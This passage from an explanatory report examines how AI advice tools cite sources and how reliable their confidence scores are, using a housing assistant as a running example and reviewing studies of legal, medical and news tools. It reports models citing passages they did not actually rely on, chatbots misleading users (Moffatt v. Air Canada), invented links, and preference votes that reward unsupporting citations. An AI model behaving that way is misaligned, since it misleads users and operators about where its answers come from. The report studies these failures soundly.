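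In stage three, the model receives the surviving sentences with their labels, and the original passages. Its instructions are to put the sentences in order, remove repetition and merge the labels without changing the meaning. VeriCite does not check this final text, so any error the model introduces while merging will reach the reader. An operator could fix this by running the entailment check on the final text too.

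None of this would likely have prevented the tenant from getting the wrong deadline. The page from the other jurisdiction looks helpful, the 30-day sentence follows from it, and the label is correct.

### Citation recall and precision

The two usual scores for citations come from ALCE, the benchmark that Gao and colleagues published with their 2023 experiments. Both use the function φ.

A sentence has a citation recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and follows from its cited passages taken together, and 0 otherwise. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.

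A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not support the sentence but the sentence's other cited passages together do. The answer's precision is the average precision of its citations.

Suppose the housing assistant has retrieved four passages:

- **A:** Landlords must keep heating in working order.
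- **B:** Tenants must report a fault in writing before they file a claim. The filing period starts on the day of the report.
- **C:** The filing period is 30 days.
- **D:** Filing a claim costs €40. Tenants on housing benefit pay nothing.

It writes five sentences with six citations.

| Sentence | Citations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your landlord must keep the heating working. | A | 1 | A: 1 |
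| You must report the fault in writing before you file a claim. | B, D | 1 | B: 1, D: 0 |
| You have 30 days from the day of your written report to file. | B, C | 1 | B: 1, C: 1 |
| Filing is free. | D | 0 | D: 0 |
| Most tenants win these claims. | None | 0 | – |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. In the second sentence, D is irrelevant because B is enough on its own. In the third, neither passage is enough alone but the two together are, so both citations count.

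Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the entailment model cannot detect partial support, and the fourth sentence shows this weakness. Passage D supports "filing is free" for some tenants, and a reader who opened it would find the correction immediately, yet the citation scores the same as a link to an unrelated page.

Deleting the last two sentences would raise recall to 100% and precision to 80%. But suppose passage C comes from a page about another jurisdiction, and the program dropped the page's title, the only place that named the jurisdiction, when it split the page into passages. The sentence with the wrong deadline would still have perfect scores.

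### How far to trust an automatic check

Gao and colleagues' entailment model matched human judgements about 85% of the time on recall and 78% on precision. Such checks improve citations. VeriCite raised citation F1 (the harmonic mean of recall and precision) by 6 to 12 points over the best alternative across five open models and four sets of questions. When Qian and colleagues switched off the entailment check for one model, its F1 on one dataset fell from 78 to 69.

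The answers contained 41.6% of the expected facts both with and without the check. This measure doesn't count false sentences, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers would have seen fewer errors with the check. VeriCite also did less well on questions that need facts from several passages, probably because stage two reads each passage alone. With three of the five models, it answered fewer of these questions correctly than the best alternative did. The 30-day sentence in the example likewise needs facts from both B and C.

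The gain in citation quality may also be somewhat inflated, because VeriCite filters sentences with TRUE, the entailment model that ALCE uses for scoring. Such inflation occurred when Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. The automatic score rose by 8.6 points, but human raters found an improvement of only 4.6 points.

A checker that works on one collection of questions can also fail on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested eight automatic scorers on statements that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. It measured each scorer's AUROC, the probability that the scorer gives a randomly chosen supported statement a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect scorer has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows three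 of the eight. MiniCheck is a model trained to check claims against documents, while BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning without judging whether one follows from the other.

| Dataset | Entailment model | MiniCheck | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| LFQA | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
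| HAGRID | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA, which has short claims, and on HAGRID, which has long answers. It was close to guessing on LFQA, where the answers are about as long as HAGRID's, so answer length can't fully explain the failure. Long evidence may be the problem, since LFQA's passages run to about 320 words while HAGRID's evidence consists of short quotations. The failure doesn't extend to all entailment models, since one trained on different data reached 0.72 on LFQA.

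The scorer with the best average on published datasets may not be the best one for an operator's own data. Ding and colleagues simulated this by choosing a scorer on three datasets and testing it on a fourth. On average, its AUROC was 0.17 below that of the best scorer for the fourth dataset. When they always used MiniCheck, the gap was only 0.04. They recommend comparing scorers on a human-labelled sample of the operator's own data. For the housing assistant, this means having advisers label a few hundred pairs of sentences and passages from its own guidance.

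A general-purpose model can also be prompted to judge whether the passage supports the sentence. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the audit's four main datasets, with no collapse on LFQA. But it cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers, its verdicts could vary between runs, and it returned no usable score for 15% of the items. Adding a second judge provides limited reassurance. In a separate test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed strongly with each other (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47).

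Even an accurate support check measures only part of what makes a citation good. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about inertia that cites a science-fiction film script. The script supports the sentence, but a physics book among the retrieved passages would have been a better source. An entailment check can't detect this because it uses only the cited passages. Xu and colleagues had people rate the citations in 1,000 answers from 1 to 5, taking credibility and redundancy into account. ALCE-style recall correlated with these ratings at only 0.22, while a model-based score that also used the uncited passages reached 0.67. This is consistent with the good agreement that Gao and colleagues found, since their raters judged only whether the passages supported the sentence. For advice, the broader judgement is usually the one that matters, because a landlord's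 blog and the housing statute can support the same sentence without being equally reliable.

### Supported but unfaithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term post-rationalisation for cases in which a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that seems to fit. For a citation to be faithful, they argue, the passage must have causally affected the sentence. By that standard, matching passages to finished sentences is unfaithful by design, however good the support. (Some methods instead trace a finished sentence to its sources through signals inside the model, such as attention patterns. *C²-Cite* (2026) notes the extra computing cost of this second step.)

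Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different passage. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered questions from five passages with one citation per sentence. The researchers then copied four words from a sentence of the answer into a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article was still among the passages.

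The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of the sentences on three Wikipedia-based datasets and for 3% on a dataset of other web pages. The rates were about the same for three versions of the model that developers had trained further with rewards for correct answers. Wallat and colleagues had reported rates of up to 57%, but they used a different model and had no control run to show how often it would have cited the altered passage anyway. The newer figures are more trustworthy, but they don't give the total rate of unfaithful citations, because a model can answer from memory and still keep its original citation when the words are planted.

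van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model to see what triggers a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, one component at a time, and measured how far this changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence.

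Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on the name "Uganda". When the name appears in both the document and the question, early layers of the model in effect mark it as a match, and later layers use that mark to help determine whether to cite. The question is identical in both runs, yet swapping the internal values at that one name was enough to restore or remove the citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, though one would expect them to matter more if the model cited because it had taken the answer from the document.

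The model therefore appears to decide whether to cite largely from shallow cues such as matching names. The evidence comes from one small model and mostly from questions with a single document. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they cannot say how far that process overlaps with the decision to cite. If larger models work similarly, they would easily cite a page from the wrong jurisdiction, because it shares nearly all its terms with the right one.

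Faithfulness hardly matters to a reader who only wants to verify a sentence. If the cited page supports the sentence, is correct and applies to the case, it makes no difference whether the model read the rule there or remembered it. Lawyers do much the same when they know a rule by heart and then look up the section number.

Whether an answer is faithful, meaning that the model relied on the source it cites, matters more to the operator. Suppose the law changes and the operator updates the guidance from 30 days to 60. A model that relies on the page will give the new deadline, while a model that answers from memory may go on saying 30 days and still cite the page. Investigators face the same problem, because removing the cited passage won't fix an error that came from the model's training. The problem also limits what an operator can infer from good results. Van Dort and Heuss give the example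 of a medical assistant that recalls a drug interaction from training and cites a document that happens to confirm it. The document supports the answer, but this is no evidence that the assistant will follow its documents on the next question, where its memory may be wrong. An operator who promises that answers come only from official guidance needs to test faithfulness separately, by altering passages and rerunning questions as an investigator would.

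### Provenance and receipts

Source provenance is the record of which documents, and which versions of them, an answer is based on. It shows where a passage came from, which support checks and faithfulness tests do not examine. *Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) sets out a detailed design for such a record, but the design is untested and its performance figures are targets.

Each document in the collection carries a hash of its exact version, the dates between which it applies, its jurisdiction and a trust tier for its source. The hash is needed because the page behind a link can change, and the dates are needed because a rule can take effect months after it is published. The trust tier lets the system prefer a statute to a leaflet that paraphrases it.

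Before an answer goes out, a gate rejects passages from outside the permitted jurisdiction or dates. If a passage's jurisdiction or date is missing, the system may estimate it. If the estimate is too uncertain, the system abstains and reports the document for cataloguing. Such a gate could have stopped the tenant's wrong deadline, which passed every check of whether the sources supported it, but the assistant would have had to ask her where she lived.

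Le Ray also requires at least two independent passages behind every answer. The system checks whether each pair of documents traces back to a common source, and calculates independence as 1 minus the share of pairs that do. If one of the three pairs among three documents has a common source, the result is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, just below the design's minimum of 0.70. This guards against counting three copies of one mistake as three confirmations. The requirement suits law less well, because a filing deadline may have only one authoritative source, and the assistant would then abstain even if it had retrieved the correct statute.

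Under this design, each answer comes with a signed receipt containing hashes of the answer and the cited passages, the results of the checks, and a proof that the passages belonged to a particular version of the collection. The proof uses the same kind of hash tree as the log checkpoints described earlier. If the tenant keeps the receipt and a copy of the passage, she can show months later which wording the answer cited, even if the operator has rewritten the page. The receipt proves what the system cited and which checks it recorded, but Le Ray does not claim that it proves the source is true.

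### What a passed support check establishes

If the 30-day sentence passes its support check, this checker, with its current settings, has classified the sentence as following from the stored text of the cited passages. If that classification is right, and the passages are true and apply to the tenant, then the sentence is true for her.

The checker reads only the passages it receives, so it cannot show that they are true, current or complete, or that no other source contradicts them. An official page may contain a mistake, and a sentence that follows from it can still pass the check. The stored copy may be older than the latest amendment. An exception for tenants who have already complained to the council could be in the next paragraph of the page, which the program cut into a separate passage. The search may also have missed the statute that applies where the tenant lives.

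## How often cited sources support the advice, and whether readers check

Tests of citation quality often use questions from research datasets. Researchers have also put realistic questions to commercial AI tools for law, medicine and news and compared the answers with their sources. They count failures differently in each field, so failure rates can't be compared directly across fields.

### Law

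In 2024 LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool, Lexis+ AI. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested that tool and two from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three search a legal database before they answer. Between March and May 2024 the researchers asked each tool 202 questions about US law. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not pick the ones that made a tool look bad. They graded the answers by hand, and another grader who independently marked 48 of them agreed with the original grades 85% of the time.

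An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement, or if it cited a source that did not support its claim or did not apply. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave correct information without a citation.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

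All three hallucinated less than OpenAI's GPT-4 did when it answered from memory. But Ask Practical Law AI looks better in the last column than it should, because it rarely gave a complete answer. Of its complete answers, 46% were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's rate was high partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and so contained more statements that could be wrong.

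About a third of the questions concerned recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions, where the researchers expected errors. Hallucination rates might therefore be lower for a lawyer's everyday questions, though the tools also hallucinated often on general questions such as those in bar exams.

A later test included newer products but provides less information about citations. In July 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI put 200 US legal questions to ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. According to Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), ChatGPT and the legal products scored about 80% for accuracy. The legal products were 6 points ahead on "authoritativeness", a grade for citing relevant and valid sources. All four scored higher than a group of lawyers who worked without AI.

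These results are encouraging, but a grade for an answer's sources doesn't show how many individual citations failed. Companies could also withdraw their products before publication. More importantly for advice, the questions specified which jurisdiction to search, unlike the tenant's question. On the 14 questions that involved several jurisdictions, scores averaged 14 points lower, although ChatGPT's did not fall.

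### Medicine

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that tests medical citations. It prompts a model to answer a health question and cite sources, splits the answer into separate statements, downloads the cited pages and uses another language model to check whether they support each statement. The researchers ran it on seven models with 800 questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

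Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half its answers contained at least one of them. If unsupported statements were spread randomly, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time. Since about half the answers were fully supported, the unsupported statements probably cluster in certain answers. An operator could look for the kinds of question that lead to unsupported statements.

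An unsupported claim can still be true. A model may give a correct dose but link to a page that doesn't include it. The answer leaves the patient no worse off, but they can't use the link to verify it. SourceCheckup also relies on an automatic judge, which has the usual weaknesses of such judges, although doctors who checked a sample mostly agreed with its judgments.

### News

The largest study of AI answers to news questions comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 31% had a significant sourcing problem, meaning that the answer gave no sources, cited sources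 that did not contain the claim, or described its sources wrongly.

Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%. The journalists also found significant accuracy problems in 20% of all answers.

The broadcasters were judging how rival products treated their own journalism, which gave them a reason to be strict. They also told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have led assistants to credit a broadcaster with material they had found elsewhere. Even so, the share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

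Tests from 2026 suggest that newer chatbots handle news fairly well, but the tests do not measure citations. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes an experiment in which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement.

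### Long research reports

Several companies sell "deep research" tools, which search the web for several minutes and write a report with dozens of citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested both these tools and ordinary AI search, using products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and You.com. It checked the statements in each answer against the cited pages. Between 40% and 80% of the citations supported their statements, depending on the system.

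A report with 100 citations, 80% of them accurate, contains 20 bad ones, and a reader can identify them only by opening all 100. Very few people would do this for a question about their rent, and they may well assume that a report with many references is better researched.

All these figures describe products from 2023 to 2025. Companies have since replaced the models, and current ones may fail much less often. The types of failure will probably change less, because some arise as much from the documents and the question as from the model.

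### Four kinds of citation failure

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health information, suggests asking whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's context and intended action. A source can be inadequate because it is unreliable or because it is about a different situation. It helps to separate these two faults because they need different remedies.

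| Failure | Example | How a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Copilot gave a plausible link to a news page that never existed | Open the link |
| It does not support the statement | Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri camping ban as law and cited the ruling that struck it down | Read the source carefully |
| It is unreliable | Perplexity took a satirical column as evidence of hostility to Tesla drivers | Know or research who wrote it |
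| It does not apply to the case | Copilot said NATO had 30 members, citing a 2023 article from before Sweden joined | Know what has changed, or what is different about the case |

Invented sources are the easiest to detect, yet they still get past professionals. By October 2025, Vals AI had counted more than 370 reported instances worldwide of legal practitioners filing AI-assisted court papers with invented citations or faulty legal analysis. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an audit that found 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000. Such fakes are still rare, but the rate rose twelvefold between 2023 and 2025. Retrieval helps because a program can copy the link from a document it has found instead of letting the model write one. It did not eliminate the problem in the EBU's test, where Gemini,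 Copilot and ChatGPT all produced links to pages that did not exist.

Unsupported statements are far more common. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues audited four AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes this result and reports that nearly 40% of the sources listed by four Chinese services, Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen, contributed nothing to the text of the answer. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, who took part in the EBU study, called such references "ceremonial citations". In one case, Perplexity listed nine articles for a question about the Gulf of Mexico but used only three. The other six included a 2012 story about mumps.

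An answer can also link to the right document and still be seriously wrong. The Missouri ruling describes the camping ban before striking it down, so a reader who searched it for the word "camping" would find a passage that seemed to confirm the answer. They would have to read on to the court's decision to discover the mistake.

AI-written web pages are a growing concern for source reliability. Zhen and colleagues report that Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) audited four AI search engines and estimated that about 16% of the cited sources were AI-generated. AI-written pages can be accurate, and any such estimate depends on how well the researchers could recognise AI text. But several websites may publish the same invented deadline, so a second or third citation may add no confirmation.

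Assistants also choose poor sources written by people. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports, and ChatGPT relied on a Reddit discussion to explain voting in eastern Germany. An operator can prevent most of this by restricting the search to official documents, as GOV.UK Chat does. This doesn't help when a sound source doesn't apply to the case.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which gives the NATO example, notes that Copilot accurately reported the 2023 article, which was out of date. In another answer from the same study, ChatGPT presented a count of UK bird flu cases as the total for the UK and Europe. The tenant's 30-day deadline was the same sort of error.

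Magesh and colleagues count a citation as bad if the source doesn't apply to the question. SourceCheckup tests only whether the cited pages support the statement, so it would pass the tenant's answer. Its failure rates could therefore understate the problem for people who will act on the advice, even though it counts many harmless mismatches as failures.

### How often readers open the sources

A citation protects a reader only if someone opens it. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. People often describe their own habits flatteringly, and the behaviour that researchers have recorded directly looks worse. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. When a Google results page included an AI summary,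 they clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits.

Most Google searches have little at stake, so a tenant facing a court deadline has more reason to check a source than the typical searcher. Both figures give a sense of how much protection an operator can expect, though neither measures how people behave when they ask for advice. If the housing assistant attaches a link to each of its 80 wrong answers a day and a quarter of the tenants open it, 20 people will see the source. If half of them notice the problem, 10 tenants avoid the error and 70 do not. If tenants behaved like the people in the Pew study, fewer than one a day would open the link.

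The low rates are understandable, because people use an assistant to avoid reading the guidance, and checking a link means reading it anyway. *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes verification as an extra task that comes after the user already has a convenient answer. In health, users may also lack the time, language skills, knowledge or journal access needed to check. Some of the EBU's examples linked to paywalled articles.

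### Trust in citations that nobody has checked

People may trust an answer more just because it has citations. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* by letting participants ask a commercial chatbot questions. The researchers attached zero, one or five citations to each answer, some relevant and others random. They recorded whether participants opened the citations and asked them how much they trusted the answer.

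Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random and irrelevant. Those who opened the citations trusted the answers less, but it is unclear why. Opening a link may have exposed a bad source, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look. The effect of the random citations is clearer because the researchers decided which answers received them.

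In *Search Arena*, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on which of two AI search systems gave the better answer. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, including citations that did not directly support the claims attached to them. If a company trains or selects its models by such votes, it will reward them for adding links, whether or not the links support the claims.

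*New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey in which people's trust in AI answers depended on the news brands cited. Trusting a careful newspaper more than an unknown website is reasonable, but a reader who sees the name and doesn't open the article is trusting the assistant's claim about what the newspaper wrote. In the EBU study, for instance, Perplexity said that the German news programme Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian, but that description was not on the cited page.

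These experiments measured trust and preference but did not follow people who acted on advice, so they are not enough to conclude that citations do more harm than good. But for a reader who won't open them, bad citations can be worse than none because they remove a reason for caution.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

If a linked page had the correct information, an operator might argue that the user is to blame for not opening it. Air Canada tried a version of this defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

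Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While looking for flights, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an airline page stating that the policy did not apply after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the refund.

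Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation and sent it to the airline. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link and said the airline would update the chatbot. The airline argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member said this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

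The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss. The argument about the correct page bears on whether the reliance was reasonable. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not explained why its bereavement travel page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

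The Air Canada decision does not bind other courts, and some operators could distinguish their cases from it. Air Canada had written both the chatbot's words and the page, whereas the operator of an independent assistant that links to a government website could argue that everyone knows the government's page is more authoritative. The operator could also display a clear warning and ask users to confirm deadlines on that page. This defence would be stronger, but it would still have to overcome the tribunal's objection that people shouldn't have to repeat work a service has offered to do for them. The Munich court rejected a similar argument from Google in the case over its AI summaries.

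The housing assistant's operator would be in a worse position than Air Canada. If Moffatt had opened the link, the page would have contradicted the chatbot. The tenant's link led to a page that gave the same wrong deadline, so opening it might only have reassured her.

### When citations work well

Citations are much more useful to people who know the subject. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study of physicians in the United States and the Netherlands, one doctor preferred Perplexity because it names its sources, so the doctor can check them. A physician can often recognise a weak source from its title, and can see that a trial in young men provides little evidence about an elderly woman. Some of the doctors also relied on gut feeling or asked the model further questions, so even trained readers don't always open the source. The study relied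 on the doctors' own accounts and did not count the errors they caught.

Without citations, a careful reader has to search for the evidence. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports that evaluating and fact-checking AI answers to background medical questions took between 10 and 60 minutes per review. Only one of the four models used, Perplexity, provided scientific citations. The paper does not measure how much time a good citation saves, but checking one identified passage should be much quicker than searching the literature for it.

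In the legal test, Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without giving a citation. They suspect that the tool wrote the sentence first and then removed links to cases that its database had flagged as bad law. A link to the overruled case would have been more useful than no citation, because a lawyer who opened it would have seen the warning.

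Operators can make checking easier still. Schreieder and colleagues point out that a citation directly after a claim lets readers verify that claim, while a quotation or highlighted passage also shows them where to look. When giving a deadline, the assistant could also show the jurisdiction, the date of the page and the sentence that states the rule. Even if the tenant didn't know housing law, seeing the name of another place beside "30 days" would have given her a fair chance of noticing the mistake without opening the source.

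When one reader finds an error, the operator can also correct it for others. If a housing adviser discovers that a page from another jurisdiction led to a wrong deadline, the operator can remove the page from the search or label it properly, then search the audit log for every answer that relied on the same passage. It can warn the tenants who received those answers if it has their contact details.

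## Where a confidence score comes from and how good it is

Few readers open the citations, so the housing assistant has to catch most of its wrong answers by referring questions to a human when the confidence score is too low. The answer given to the tenant scored 0.91, above the threshold of 0.80. An operator can calculate this score in several very different ways, and some of them give nearly every answer a high score.

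### How a system calculates the score

The most direct source of a confidence score is the probability the model gives each word it outputs. For a multiple-choice question, a program can read the probability of the chosen letter. A sentence has many tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the program has to combine their probabilities. It often averages them, which can hide a low probability on the token that matters. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a term it writes as five tokens. The first, "Ant", had a low probability, but the other four were almost certain once the model had written it, so the average was 0.754.

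The program can also show the model its finished answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of the token for "true". Researchers call this score P(True), and *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the exact prompts.

A simpler method is to ask the model for a percentage. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, sent each model a medical question with the answer it had just given and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100. Models generate this score as they generate any other text, and they tend to produce a few high values. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, found that nine models consistently gave scores above 80, in multiples of five, whether their answers were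 right or wrong.

To measure agreement, a program sends a model the same question many times with random sampling and counts how often the most common answer appears. If the answers are free text, the program first groups those that mean the same thing, such as "30 days" and "within thirty days". A method called semantic entropy does this grouping, then measures how widely the samples are spread over the groups. The samples can also come from different models.

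A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. A developer runs the model on questions with known answers, saves these numbers, and trains the classifier to predict from them which of the model's answers were right. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activity just after the model read the question, before it wrote anything.

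The score can also come from the evidence. An entailment model can rate how well the retrieved passages support each sentence, as in the citation checks described earlier. Ren and colleagues' method, MedConf, compares a diagnosis with what the patient has reported. It retrieves medical texts about the diagnosis, lists the expected symptoms by importance, and marks each as supported, missing or contradicted. The model then turns this list into a score. In their example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. The score is only 30 out of 100 because other decisive symptoms are missing.

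Since September 2026 operators have also been able to use decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each instead of writing text. The first was TypeSafe's Jev. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, paid between $0.01 and $0.06 per 1,000 questions for four decision models, and between $0.07 and $0.66 for six ordinary language models.

| Score | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
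|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | Provider discloses token probabilities | Almost none |
| P(True) | Provider discloses token probabilities | One short call to the model |
| Stated percentage | Ordinary chat access | A few words or one short call |
| Agreement | Ordinary chat access | One full answer per sample |
| Probe | A copy of the model, and labelled answers | Almost none once trained |
| Evidence score | A document collection and a checker | A search and one or more calls |
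| Decision model | A second model, and a fixed list of options | One cheap call |

How much access people have to a model often determines which confidence method they can use. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in 2024 because neither disclosed token probabilities. Sixteen of the 27 methods that Ren and colleagues compared need access to a model's internal values or probabilities.

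### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct. It discriminates if right answers score higher than wrong ones. Referral to humans depends mainly on discrimination, because the system has to pick out the answers to withhold.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first property. The program sorts *n* answers into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its answers that are right:

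ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, accₘ is the share that are right, and confₘ is their average score. An ECE of 0.10 means scores and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is also used for the citation checkers. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

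Suppose the housing assistant has given ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and the operator has calculated two scores for each. The last column is for recalibration.

| Answer | Score A | Score B | Score B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 2, right | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 3, right | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 4, right | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 5, right | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
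| 6, right | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 7, right | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 8, wrong | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 9, wrong | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 10, wrong | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

Score A averages 0.70, and 70% of the answers are right. With bins 0.2 wide, all ten answers fall into the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, and the ECE is 0. But across the 21 possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, the right answer scores higher in ten, lower in ten and the same in one, so the AUROC is 10.5/21, or 0.5, which is no better than guessing. If the operator withholds the three lowest-scoring answers, two of which are right, the error rate among the accepted answers falls only from 30% to 29%.

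Score B averages 0.96, so its ECE is 0.26. Anyone who read the scores as probabilities of being correct would be badly misled. But every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and a threshold of 0.95 would stop exactly the three wrong answers.

ECE also depends on the bins. With bins 0.1 wide, score A's ECE is 0.07, although the score is the same. ECE values from studies with different bins are therefore only roughly comparable.

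### What recalibration can repair

An operator with labelled answers can correct score B's scale. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. For a single probability *p*, this means dividing the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by the constant. With a constant of 4, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.76 and a score of 0.91 becomes 0.64, as in the last column of the table. The average is now 0.70, the ECE is close to 0 with the wide bins, and the AUROC is still 1.

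Score A and the rescaled score B now have the same average and range, but only score B is useful for deferral. Rescaling score A cannot make it useful, because rescaling leaves the answers in the same order.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a study mainly of whether models act on their confidence, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) chose the temperature-scaling constant using 1,000 labelled questions and kept another 1,000 for the main test. They treat AUROC as unaffected by temperature scaling. With more than two options, however, rescaling can slightly change how answers rank by confidence, because the rescaled value also depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other options. An operator can't assume that these changes will improve the ranking.

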